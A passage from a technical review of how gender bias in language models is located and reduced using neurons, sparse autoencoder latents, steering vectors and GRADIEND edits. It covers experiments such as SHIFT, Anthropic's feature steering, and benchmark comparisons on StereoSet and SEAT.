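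The second experiment covered groups of neurons in GPT-2 and the smallest Llama 3.2. D'Souza trained a classifier to tell stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences using the values output by the attention heads. Removing about 5% of these values reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, but removing the most important ones from the language models barely changed their StereoSet scores. This score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers the stereotyped completion, so 50% is balanced. It fell from 55.97% to 55.85% in GPT-2 and from 58.22% to 57.68% in Llama.

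D'Souza suggests that polysemanticity is responsible and proposes sparse autoencoders as a remedy. The experiments don't establish this, partly because of how neurons were selected. The first experiment selected them by the ratio of a neuron's activations on different completions. Some ratios exceeded 700,000, but a ratio can be that large simply because its denominator is close to zero (0.7 / 0.000001 = 700,000), so it is weak evidence of how much a neuron contributes to the stereotype. Only 255 of that experiment's 2,106 sentences are about gender, so the result is mostly about race and professions.

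A deeper problem is that D'Souza treated the outputs of GPT-2's feed-forward block as its neurons and switched those off. The block expands each vector to 3,072 hidden neurons, applies a non-linear function to each one separately, and then mixes them into 768 outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of all 3,072 hidden neurons, so it would respond to many different things even if each hidden neuron stood for a single concept.

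Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that preserves Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs when all other units stay at their average values. They needed about 100 times as many block outputs as hidden neurons. With a better ranking method, about 200 hidden neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and hidden neurons did as well as autoencoder latents. Choosing between "is" and "are" resembles choosing between "he" and "she", but stereotypes may involve a wider range of words and need more neurons.

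Recent work suggests another explanation for D'Souza's results. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If stereotypes work the same way, switching off one neuron would achieve little even if every neuron were monosemantic. D'Souza similarly proposes that parallel paths carry the same signal and that the token embeddings already contain much of it, a redundancy that an autoencoder would not remove.

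Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them. In this view, many responses that seem unrelated grew out of one original function. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the estimate of roughly 90% depends on what counts as a single concept.

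Others are not persuaded. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), a summary of the magazine's coverage. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most relevant to a concept respond to others too, although different concepts tend to produce activations of different sizes. Turner, Wu and Batson still described neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), and described methods like autoencoders as a way to deal with this. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% estimate by labelling neurons.

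The practical results support trying neurons again. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods, though they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons also requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. D'Souza's experiments are therefore a weak argument for autoencoders. A fair test would rank hidden neurons and autoencoder latents by their effect on the same sentences about nurses and engineers, then switch off the same number of each.

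### Looking for gender or looking for anything

Drechsel and Herbold make a different argument against autoencoders, that the desired feature may never appear among the latents. Complete absence seems unlikely for gender, because gender is common in text and autoencoders have already found related features. Besides those in Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma, *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports latents for gender and professions in the text encoder of an image generator. *Effectiveness of Sparse Autoencoder for understanding and removing gender bias in LLMs*, a 2024 workshop paper, also used an autoencoder to identify the parts of a model that cause gender bias.

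The more serious risk is that an engineer finds several convincing gender latents but still misses much of what the model represents about gender, because of splitting, absorption and reconstruction error. Zhu and colleagues also cite studies in which two autoencoders trained on the same data learned different latents because they started from different random values. GRADIEND's encoder gave nearly identical results across runs for GPT-2 and the LLaMA models, though not for the smaller BERT.

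Drechsel and Herbold's other objections have become less important. Training many latents takes a lot of compute, but Arora and colleagues could use ready-made autoencoders for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Covering a single layer is common but not required. An autoencoder with 12,288 latents for one layer of GPT-2 has about 19 million parameters, so twelve of them, one for each layer, would have about 227 million. That is fewer than the roughly 370 million of a GRADIEND for the whole model.

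Supervised methods have an advantage when a researcher already knows which concept to target. Zhu and colleagues note that subtracting the average activations of two labelled groups has often steered models better than autoencoder latents. AbsTopK roughly matched this method in their tests, but the tests covered harmful requests and general knowledge, not gender. Text is also easy to label for "he" and "she", so the autoencoder's ability to work without labels saves little effort here.

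The main advantage of a sparse autoencoder is that it can find things nobody thought to label. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), a position paper, recommends autoencoders for this purpose. GRADIEND can't make such discoveries, because it learns only from the contrast it is given. It also places the two genders at opposite ends of one scale by design, so one would not infer from its single number that a model treats men as the default. The asymmetry in Gemma was found because male and female features were separate and someone looked at both.

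Researchers could also use the two methods to check each other. For example, they could run the original GPT-2 and a GRADIEND-edited version on the same neutral sentences and compare the resulting latents. Changes in latents for medicine or sport would suggest side effects that BalancedBS doesn't measure, as long as the autoencoder reconstructs the edited model's activations about as well as the original's.

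## Suppressing gender features while the model runs

Once researchers have found latents related to gender, they can suppress them whenever the model processes text, without changing its weights. Code intercepts the activations at a layer, changes the latents' contribution, and passes the result on.

### Zeroing, clamping and subtracting

Suppose that latent j has activation z_j and a decoder direction d_j of length 1. Changing its activation to a new value c turns the model's activations x into:

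x′ = x + (c − z_j) · d_j

Ablating the latent sets c to 0. Clamping holds c at another value on every input, such as the latent's average on ordinary text. Two other operations use only the latent's direction. Constant steering adds the same multiple of that direction to x on every input (x′ = x + s · d_j). Projection subtracts the component of x along that direction, as in the earlier example with colours.

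In the example with four latents above, the activations for "The nurse said that she" have a share of 2 along the female direction. Suppose that "The nurse said that he" has a share of −2. The female latent is then inactive, because ordinary latents can't be negative. The operations have quite different effects on the two sentences:

| Operation | Share along the female direction for "she" | For "he" |
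|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −2 |
| Set the female latent to 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Clamp the female latent to 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Constant steering with s = −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Projection | 0 | 0 |

Ablation removes one gender and leaves the other unchanged. Constant steering makes the second sentence twice as male. Only projection treats both sentences the same way, but it also removes the factual gender from each.

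Engineers can also make the change depend on the latent's activation. *debiaSAE* (2024), a study of models that process both images and text, describes steering only the tokens where the activation exceeds a threshold, or steering every token if at least one exceeds it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) proposes strongly reducing activation values that occur almost only with the target concept, and more cautiously reducing values that also occur with other concepts.

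### What to do with the reconstruction error

The simplest code changes the latent, then replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This also deletes everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. In the example, ablating the female latent in the reconstruction gives (0, 0, 1), while the formula above gives (0.06, −0.08, 1). The difference is the small sport contribution, which is unrelated to gender.

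*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) therefore calculates the autoencoder's reconstruction error and adds it back after changing the latents. In the paper's autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, this error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Removing the errors from the activations that pass between layers severely disrupted the model.

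Adding the reconstruction error back also returns any gender information it contains to the model. Leaving the error out makes the results harder to interpret, because a fall in bias could come from the poor reconstruction instead of the suppressed latent. A control run that uses the reconstruction without changing any latent can separate these two effects.

### Why the condition doesn't fit into the weights

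Projection is a linear operation, so where the activations come straight from a linear layer, an engineer can multiply it into that layer's weights, as Limisiewicz and colleagues did with LEACE. Ablation isn't linear, because it subtracts something only when the latent is active. For a penalty-trained autoencoder:

x′ = x − max(0, w_j · x + b_j) · d_j

Here w_j is the latent's row in the encoder and b_j is its constant. In the example, ablation turns an activation of 2d_j into zero but leaves −2d_j unchanged. No matrix can do this, because any matrix that sends 2d_j to zero also sends −2d_j to zero. Adding a constant doesn't help, because zero, the midpoint of the two inputs, would then have to go to −d_j, the midpoint of the two outputs, whereas ablation leaves zero unchanged.

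An engineer could add a unit to the network that checks the condition, but this would extend the architecture instead of adjusting the existing weights. With a top-k autoencoder, the unit would also need the activations of all the other latents to determine whether the gender latent is among the k largest. In practice, ablation therefore remains a run-time correction.

### SHIFT and the biographies of professors and nurses

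Marks and colleagues used ablation in the best-known experiment on gender and sparse autoencoders. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), corrects a classifier that has learned to rely on the wrong information.

The data come from Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies from the web. Each is labeled with the person's occupation, one of 28, and their gender, which the collection's creators inferred from pronouns. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Because gender and profession coincided perfectly, the training labels didn't indicate which of the two the classifier was supposed to learn. The researchers then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

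SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent contributes to the classifier's predictions, and keep those with the largest effects. This left 67 latents.
2. Have a person inspect each one, looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Some, for example, promoted words associated with women in biographies of women.
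3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same biased biographies, with those latents still at zero.

At no point does SHIFT require biographies in which gender and profession come apart. Most earlier methods for removing unwanted signals do.

The table below shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's profession, and how often it matched the gender that went with that answer in training. For gender, 50% is ideal. The last two columns follow from these figures. If a is the accuracy for male professors and female nurses, and b the accuracy for female professors and male nurses, the profession figure is (a + b)/2 and the gender figure is (a + 1 − b)/2, because an error about a male nurse matches his gender. Solving for a and b gives:

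a = profession + gender − ½

b = profession − gender + ½

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups | Male professors, female nurses (a) | Female professors, male nurses (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| 55 latents chosen with the balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 92.8% | 84.2% |
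| 55 neurons chosen with the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The original classifier got three-quarters of the female professors and male nurses wrong. SHIFT reduced the accuracy gap between these two groups and the male professors and female nurses from about 75 points to 8, and retraining the classifier reduced it to 4. Choosing latents by human judgement worked as well on average as choosing them with the balanced data, and better for the worst group.

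Ablation helped less on the larger Gemma-2-2B. Profession accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%, although gender accuracy fell to 51.5%. Retraining the classifier then raised profession accuracy to 95.0%. The removed latents apparently also carried some information about profession, which the classifier had to learn to do without.

Neurons did much worse than latents in this experiment. Marks and colleagues couldn't interpret most of them and gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons. But like D'Souza, they counted the outputs of feed-forward blocks as neurons, so this result is weak evidence that the hidden neurons inside the blocks would also do worse than latents.

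### An objection to the task

A classifier that reads biographies can learn gender from words like "she" and "Mrs". Removing the latents for those words may be enough to correct the classifier, even if the autoencoder has no latent for gender as a concept.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with latents from different parts of Pythia-70M. Without any ablation, the classifier was 59% accurate. Ablating latents at the embedding and in all the layers that Marks and colleagues had used raised accuracy to 88%, but ablating the embedding latents alone raised it to 86%. At the embedding, the model has not yet combined a word with its context, so a gender latent there can be little more than a detector for certain words. An accurate classifier can also be produced without an autoencoder, by deleting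 pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies before training.

This objection applies more to the experiment than to the method. Deleting "she" and "he" requires already knowing that gender is the problem. SHIFT is meant for cases where nobody knows what the unwanted signal is until they inspect the latents. Bias in Bios can't test that advantage because everyone involved already knew the signal was gender.

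The experiment also provides little evidence about stereotypes in text the model generates. It removed information about people's actual gender, which was mostly stated outright, from a classifier that didn't need it. A model does need this information to write stories, and the latents that lead it to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" may be different from the ones suppressed in the experiment.

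### A benchmark built on SHIFT

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders. They trained biased classifiers on several pairs of categories, including professors and nurses, and architects and journalists. Next, they ranked the latents by their contribution to the classifier:

contribution of latent j = (d_j · p) × (average z_j on one class − average z_j on the other)

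The first factor measures how strongly the latent's direction aligns with p, the classifier's weights. The second removes latents that are equally active on both classes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took over the human's part, scoring from 0 to 4 how closely each latent related to concepts such as gender. The final score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended concept − accuracy before)

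By this formula, the original SHIFT result would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86.

The newer top-k and JumpReLU autoencoders did better on the benchmark than standard ones with a sparsity penalty, and the best had between 20 and 100 latents active at once. A single top-k autoencoder at one layer of Pythia-70M raised accuracy to 90%, slightly higher than Marks and colleagues achieved with a whole set of older autoencoders.

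The automatic judge is only moderately reliable. On 60 latents that Karvonen and colleagues labelled by hand, its agreement with their labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It tended to miss related latents. Leaving out the judge changed the ranking of autoencoders fairly little (the scores correlated at 0.81), so users can skip it for a quick check. However, skipping it carries the danger that Méloux and colleagues warn about. Without a judge, an autoencoder with random weights did relatively well on a companion test of whether removing one concept's latents leaves other concepts intact.

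A good score also doesn't necessarily mean less gender bias. On Pythia-70M, the biased classifiers relied mainly on gender, and removing gender latents improved their accuracy on profession. On Gemma-2-2B, they relied mainly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues removed profession latents instead, until the professor and nurse classifier became better at predicting gender (from 64% to 83%) and worse at predicting profession (from 86% to 65%). This tests how well an autoencoder separates the two concepts, but it doesn't produce a debiased classifier.

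### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was the first large test on a commercial chatbot. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features from the autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues had trained. They applied constant steering to the whole text, including the user's question, with steering factors from −20 to 20.

Factors between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge. Outside that range, accuracy dropped sharply. The same limits held for all 29 features.

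Anthropic measured bias with BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), a set of multiple-choice questions covering nine kinds of bias. Many of the questions don't include enough information to answer them. For example, the model might read about a man and a woman at a hospital and have to choose which one is the nurse. The correct choice is that nobody can tell, and choosing the woman counts as a stereotyped answer.

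One feature, which Anthropic labelled "gender bias awareness", responded to discussions of gender bias. Raising its factor from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13% (apparently in percentage points), although the feature doesn't necessarily respond to texts about age. Someone who wanted to reduce gender bias with this feature would have to turn it down, which its label doesn't suggest.

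An example in Durmus and colleagues' *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) helps to explain this. Asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", the unsteered model gave six completions, five with "she" or "her" and one with "he". At a steering factor of 5, it gave one completion, with "she", and added that women have historically dominated nursing. At 12, it didn't mention the nurse and instead discussed the number of women in elementary teaching. The feature seems to make gender a topic of the answer, which could easily make a stereotyped answer more likely on a BBQ question where gender should play no role.

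The other three features in Anthropic's gender group represented similar topics, such as sexist beliefs and attitudes to working mothers. None represented whether a person is female or male. Anthropic tested features for discussion of bias, while SHIFT tested features for gender itself, so the results of one don't carry over to the other.

Two features unrelated to gender worked better. Raising "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance" tended to lower the bias scores in all nine categories. At a factor of 5, the multiple perspectives feature reduced the overall score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%. It left accuracy on BBQ roughly unchanged, while the neutrality feature lowered it slightly. Both features probably make the model more likely to answer that nobody can tell, which is right when the text is ambiguous but would be wrong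 if the text gave the answer.

Unintended effects also appeared on political questions. A feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, compared with 3.9 points for a feature about immigrants taking jobs. But written instructions had similar side effects. When Durmus and colleagues gave the model five prompts about abortion, its share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16.3% to 51.5%. Some of this spillover may therefore come from associations within the model that any steering method would activate.

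In this study, Anthropic tested 29 features out of millions, estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples, and didn't compare the features with plain steering vectors. Its conclusion that steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes seems fair for the method and model it tested.

### A race latent in clinical notes

Later work has examined more realistic tasks. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) studies race instead of gender, but the problem is similar because race can be both a fact about a patient and the source of a stereotype.

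Ahsan and Wallace trained a classifier on latents from two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, to predict from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The most predictive latent responded to "African-American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. When they increased its activation, the share of patients the model classified as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Latents associated with white patients had little or no effect. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a reason.

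As a means of detecting bias, the latent was clearly useful. Suppressing it gave mixed results. In a simple test, the models wrote short descriptions of invented patients with a given condition, and Ahsan and Wallace counted how many were Black:

| Condition | Model | Original | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the latent at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2 billion | 88% | 64% | 46% |
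| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2 billion | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9 billion | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation did better than the instruction for all three conditions. But Ahsan and Wallace replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so some of the change could come from reconstruction error. The control run described above would show whether it does.

They then tested tasks closer to clinical use, such as judging from patients' notes whether they were at risk of a condition, or deciding whether to give pain relief. Each case had two versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. The researchers measured the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", and compared it across the two versions. Race affected the answers in all five combinations of task and model.

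This time, they ablated seven race-related latents in the smaller model and nine in the larger one, which changed the gap between "yes" and "no" by only 0.01% to 2.9%. The effect of race fell slightly in two tasks (by 0.05 from 0.51 for fibroids, and by 0.03 from 0.18 for high blood pressure) and didn't change in the other three. Ablating latents in five layers at once worked no better. An instruction to make no assumptions based on race reduced the effect in four of the five tasks, although it overcorrected for cocaine.

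Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is concentrated in a few latents in simple tasks but mixed with medical concepts in complex ones. The type of output may also matter. In the first test, the model had to write the patient's race, so a latent that promotes the word "Black" controls the result almost directly. In the clinical tasks, race affects a judgement about something else, perhaps through many latents that look purely medical. Gender bias could work the same way, so an ablation that balances "he" and "she" after "nurse" might do little to reduce bias when a hiring tool scores a woman's CV.

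Results for gender are more encouraging so far, but they come from simpler tasks. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) reduced gender and race stereotypes about professions by ablating latents in the larger Gemma-2 model, without making it worse at recognising demographic groups from names. Choosing latents for their effect on the output worked best for professions, but choosing them by correlation worked better for stereotypes about education. *Effectiveness of Sparse Autoencoder for understanding and removing gender bias in LLMs* also reports that autoencoders allow targeted debiasing without extensive retraining, but its abstract gives no figures.

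### Image generators

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use a text encoder to turn a prompt into vectors, so suppressing gender in those vectors should affect the pictures. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (Wu, Wang and colleagues) tests this with a method called SAE Debias.

Wu and colleagues trained a top-k autoencoder on the text encoder's vectors for the Bias in Bios biographies. For each profession, they subtracted the average latent activations for women from those for men. When a prompt mentions one of these professions, the method decodes its difference and subtracts a small multiple of the result from the vector for the job word. For a profession outside the dataset, it mixes the stored differences, giving more weight to professions with similar latents.

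"Reducing gender bias in transformer models with monosemantic features" tests the method by generating ten images for each of 83 professions, with prompts such as "a photo of a person who works as a nurse", and having another model classify the people as male or female. Skew is the share of images that show the more common gender, averaged over professions. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, it fell from 85.18% to 83.49%, or from 707 to 693 of the 830 images. With only ten images per profession, a generator that chose each gender by a fair coin toss would average about 62%, so that is a more realistic minimum than 50%. The method removed about 7% of the skew above that minimum, which doesn't justify the paper's claim of a substantial reduction.

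The method might do better if it added the stored difference for some professions instead of subtracting it. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the difference is always male minus female, and the method always subtracts it. This pushes the pictures for every profession towards showing women, including nursing, where they would presumably become less balanced.

The older models still handled prompts that specified a man or a woman well. On these prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 showed the wrong gender in 0.84% of images before the change and 0.06% after it. The newer SDXL had the largest fall in skew, of more than 6%, but also the worst side effects. Its Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, dropped from 13.79 to 10.25, and it began to make occasional errors on prompts that specified gender.

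The autoencoder may contribute little here. Decoding the average latents for men gives their average reconstruction, and likewise for women. The decoder's constant cancels in the subtraction, which leaves:

decoded difference = average reconstruction for men − average reconstruction for women

If the autoencoder reconstructs the vectors well, this is almost the same as subtracting the original averages, which requires no autoencoder.

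### Steering along a plain gender direction

A difference-in-means vector is the difference between two groups' average activations. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) developed a version for gender and tested it on eight chat models with 1.8 to 13 billion parameters.

They asked each model which gender a sentence described, and calculated a score for each sentence x:

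s(x) = probability of female words − probability of male words

Sentences with scores between −0.05 and 0.05 counted as neutral. For the female sentences, Cyberey and colleagues subtracted the average activations of the neutral sentences, h₀, and took a weighted average of the results, so that clearer cases had more influence:

v_F = Σ s(x) · (h(x) − h₀) / Σ s(x)

They did the same for male sentences, scaled both vectors to length 1 and subtracted one from the other to get a candidate vector for each layer. They kept the one whose direction best matched the sign of s(x) on new sentences, and removed it from the activations by projection.

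The bias score is the root mean square of s(x), so 0 means the model gives female and male words equal probability for every sentence. Averaged over the eight models, the score fell from 0.57 to 0.18 with this vector and to 0.28 with ordinary difference-in-means. Results varied widely between models. Mistral-Nemo-12B's score fell from 0.65 to 0.02, while Llama 3.1 8B's score fell only to 0.32.

These reductions look much larger than those from latents, but the score doesn't distinguish bias from factual gender. About half of the sentences contained words such as "she" or "woman" that determined the answer. Cyberey and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones only in the other half. If a model scores 0.02 over both halves, the projection has also removed its ability to report a gender that the sentence states.

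The vector also needed adjusting for new tasks. On sentences with a missing pronoun, most of the activations in Qwen-1.8B had a positive share along the vector, even when the model favoured "he". Projection sets this share to 0, but if the neutral point lies above 0, the result is still male. The small experiment on Gemma-2-2B described above found a similar effect, since weakening female features there produced "man" instead of a neutral word. Cyberey and colleagues corrected the problem by measuring each input relative to the average activations, μ, of a third of the new sentences:

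x′ = x + λ · (v · (x − μ)) v

In this formula, v has length 1. With λ = −1, every input would end up at the average share instead of at 0. λ = −1.5 brought more sentences close to balance, and λ = −2 roughly swapped the model's preferences for "he" and "she". After a similar correction, the model also named jobs such as "software engineer" and "nurse" at closer rates for men's and women's names. The correction is simple but requires a sample of text from each new task.

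### Latents against simpler methods

*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes many negative results for autoencoders in steering, in removing knowledge from models and in interpretability. It cites one study that found that steering vectors can contain negative amounts of a latent, which ordinary autoencoders can't represent. AbsTopK removes this restriction for gender. The negative results fit Zhu and colleagues' remark, mentioned earlier, that difference-in-means has often steered better than latents.

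Instructions are an even simpler alternative and take almost no effort to try. They worked better than ablation in Ahsan and Wallace's clinical tasks, and Anthropic found their effects on political answers comparable to those of changing features. But they only work if the model follows them, and they can't correct a classifier that reads a model's activations directly, which is where SHIFT worked best.

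Cyberey and colleagues didn't test autoencoders, so their figures can't be compared directly with those for latents. A direct comparison would test every method on the same model and the same sentences about nurses and engineers, including some that state the person's gender. It would apply each method at the strongest setting that lowers general ability by no more than, say, 1%. Until someone runs such a test, an engineer who wants to reduce a known gender bias has good reason to start with an instruction or a plain gender direction.

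## Comparing the debiased models with other methods

Drechsel and Herbold chose their edited models using BalancedBS, so a fair evaluation of those models requires other tests. They measured bias with two established tests, StereoSet and SEAT, and general language ability with three scores. They also ran these tests on the seven older methods and on several combinations of two methods.

### What the tests ask

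Each StereoSet item is a sentence with a gap and three candidate words. For example, in "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the stereotyped word is "soft", the anti-stereotyped word is "determined" and the unrelated word is "fish". A balanced model ranks the stereotyped word above the anti-stereotyped one on 50% of items, but so does a model that ranks words at random. StereoSet therefore includes a language score, which measures how often the model ranks a meaningful word above the unrelated one.

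SEAT (Sentence Encoder Association Test) looks at a model's internal vectors instead of its predictions. It places words in very plain sentences, such as "This is Amy", "This is John", "This is a business" and "This is a wedding", and compares the vectors the model computes for them. For each sentence w about a man or a woman, the association is:

s(w) = average similarity of w to the career sentences − average similarity of w to the family sentences

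The effect size is the gap between the two groups, measured in standard deviations:

d = (average s for men − average s for women) / standard deviation of s over both groups

Suppose two sentences about men have associations of 0.3 and 0.1, and two about women have −0.1 and −0.3. The averages differ by 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.26, so the effect size d is about 1.5. The gender version has six parts, which contrast careers with family, mathematics with the arts, and science with the arts, each once with first names and once with words like "he" and "she". The final score is the average of the six effect sizes' absolute values, so 0 is ideal.

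GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language tasks that don't specifically concern bias. GLUE has nine tasks, and a typical item asks whether "The shop is open every day" contradicts "The shop closes on Sundays". SuperGLUE has eight harder tasks. One gives a statement such as "The man broke his toe" and asks whether the more likely cause is that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot.

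### How the proportional rank works

StereoSet and SEAT use different scales, so Drechsel and Herbold converted the scores to ranks. For each language model and each test, they ordered all the versions from most to least biased and calculated:

proportional rank = number of versions that did worse / (number of versions − 1)

The best version gets a rank of 1 and the worst gets 0. The ranks were then averaged over the language models, and the StereoSet and SEAT results were averaged.

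The table shows the calculation for five versions of the smaller BERT, using the published scores.

| Version | StereoSet score | Rank | SEAT score | Rank | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADIEND with INLP | 55.07 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.875 |
| INLP | 55.00 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| CDA | 59.14 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GRADIEND | 60.49 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Unedited | 61.24 | 0 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

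On StereoSet, INLP leads the combination by 0.07 points and the combination leads CDA by 4.07 points, but each gap counts as one place, or 0.25. Ranks also depend on which other versions are in the table. Adding the two versions of BERT that Drechsel and Herbold biased on purpose, with StereoSet scores of 58.95 and 59.86, lowers GRADIEND's rank on that test from 0.25 to 0.17, although its score doesn't change.

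The full comparison has 17 versions of most models, so one place in the ranking is worth about 0.06. The two LLaMA models have only 11 because Drechsel and Herbold left out CDA, dropout and all combinations that use either. They judged that the further training on a large corpus that both methods require would take too much compute for models of that size.

### The ranking for gender

| Version | Mean proportional rank |
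|---|---|
| GRADIEND with INLP | 0.88 |
| CDA with INLP | 0.75 |
| INLP | 0.67 |
| GRADIEND | 0.46 |
| CDA | 0.44 |
| Unedited | 0.17 |

GRADIEND with INLP clearly ranks best. GRADIEND alone is average or slightly below, since the mean rank in such a comparison is always 0.5, but it still does much better than no debiasing. The unedited models' rank of 0.17 also means that some debiasing methods worsened some models' scores.

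In their ICLR slides, Drechsel and Herbold call GRADIEND the "strongest weight-changing approach" for gender debiasing, which excludes INLP because it doesn't change the weights. GRADIEND's average is only 0.02 ahead of CDA's. GRADIEND's average covers 14 rankings (two tests on seven models), so dropping about three to five places in total would erase the lead. CDA's average covers only five models, and comparing the methods on those five alone could give a different result. On the smaller BERT and DistilBERT, CDA scored better than GRADIEND on both tests. The evidence supports calling the two methods about equally good.

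GRADIEND may also have had an advantage in tuning. Drechsel and Herbold picked each GRADIEND edit from 240 candidates, but mostly ran the older methods with fixed settings, such as 80 rounds for INLP. They reused existing settings for the older methods on DistilBERT and for INLP on the LLaMA models. They didn't use StereoSet or SEAT to choose the GRADIEND edits, so the search can't have fitted those tests directly, but a similar search might have improved CDA or dropout too.

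In *Modified Version of bias-bench for GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold extended the test software from *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*. They trained RLACE on the professional biographies used in the SHIFT experiment, while INLP and SentDebias were trained on Wikipedia text, so RLACE's weak results may partly reflect its training data.

### Changes in language ability

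The next table gives the change in StereoSet's language score, in percentage points, for three of the models.

| Model | GRADIEND | CDA | Dropout | INLP | GRADIEND with INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | −0.41 | +0.58 | −1.75 | +1.18 | +0.81 |
| BERT, larger | −1.31 | +0.69 | −2.57 | +0.52 | +0.19 |
| RoBERTa | −0.27 | +0.02 | −3.74 | −0.01 | +0.10 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 0.6 to 0.8 points, so only the losses from dropout are clear. GRADIEND's losses are small, but it and dropout are the only methods here with a loss on all three models. GRADIEND's biggest drop in bias on StereoSet and its biggest loss in language ability were both on the larger BERT.

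To summarise such changes over all models, Drechsel and Herbold calculated the change for each model and then averaged the changes. CDA has no results for the LLaMA models, so if they had compared overall averages instead, a difference between LLaMA's language scores and the other models' would have looked like an effect of CDA.

Scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE hardly changed. GRADIEND raised the smaller BERT's score from 78.09 to 78.37 on GLUE and from 51.82 to 52.38 on SuperGLUE, and the larger BERT's scores rose by similar amounts. The margins of error are between 1.1 and 1.9 points, so these results rule out serious damage but don't show an improvement.

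These benchmarks can also miss damage from an edit. Except for the LLaMA models, each model received extra training on a task before attempting it, which could repair some of the damage. Some tasks may also be too hard for these models to reveal any damage. SuperGLUE includes the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to. In a separate experiment, Drechsel and Herbold trained 20 versions of the smaller models on its data. Of the 104 test items, fourteen versions got 66 right (63.46%) and two got the other 38 right (36.54%). Most had apparently learned to give the same answer every time, so they had no skill at this task for an edit to damage.

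An earlier problem with GLUE shows that such scores can mislead. In the 2025 preprint, GRADIEND seemed to lower RoBERTa's score by 2.5 points, and dropout seemed to lower it by 12. But the unedited RoBERTa scored 52% on a task where the smaller BERT scored 84%. Drechsel and Herbold traced the poor results to overfitting, which had ruined one of three training runs for some tasks. For the ICLR version, they checked each model twice per pass through the data and kept the best version. The unedited RoBERTa's GLUE score rose from 77.63 to 81.65.

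### What the ranks hide

GRADIEND's average rank combines one large improvement with several small or uncertain ones. Lower scores are better in both tests here, because all the StereoSet scores are above the ideal of 50.

| Model | StereoSet before | StereoSet after | SEAT before | SEAT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
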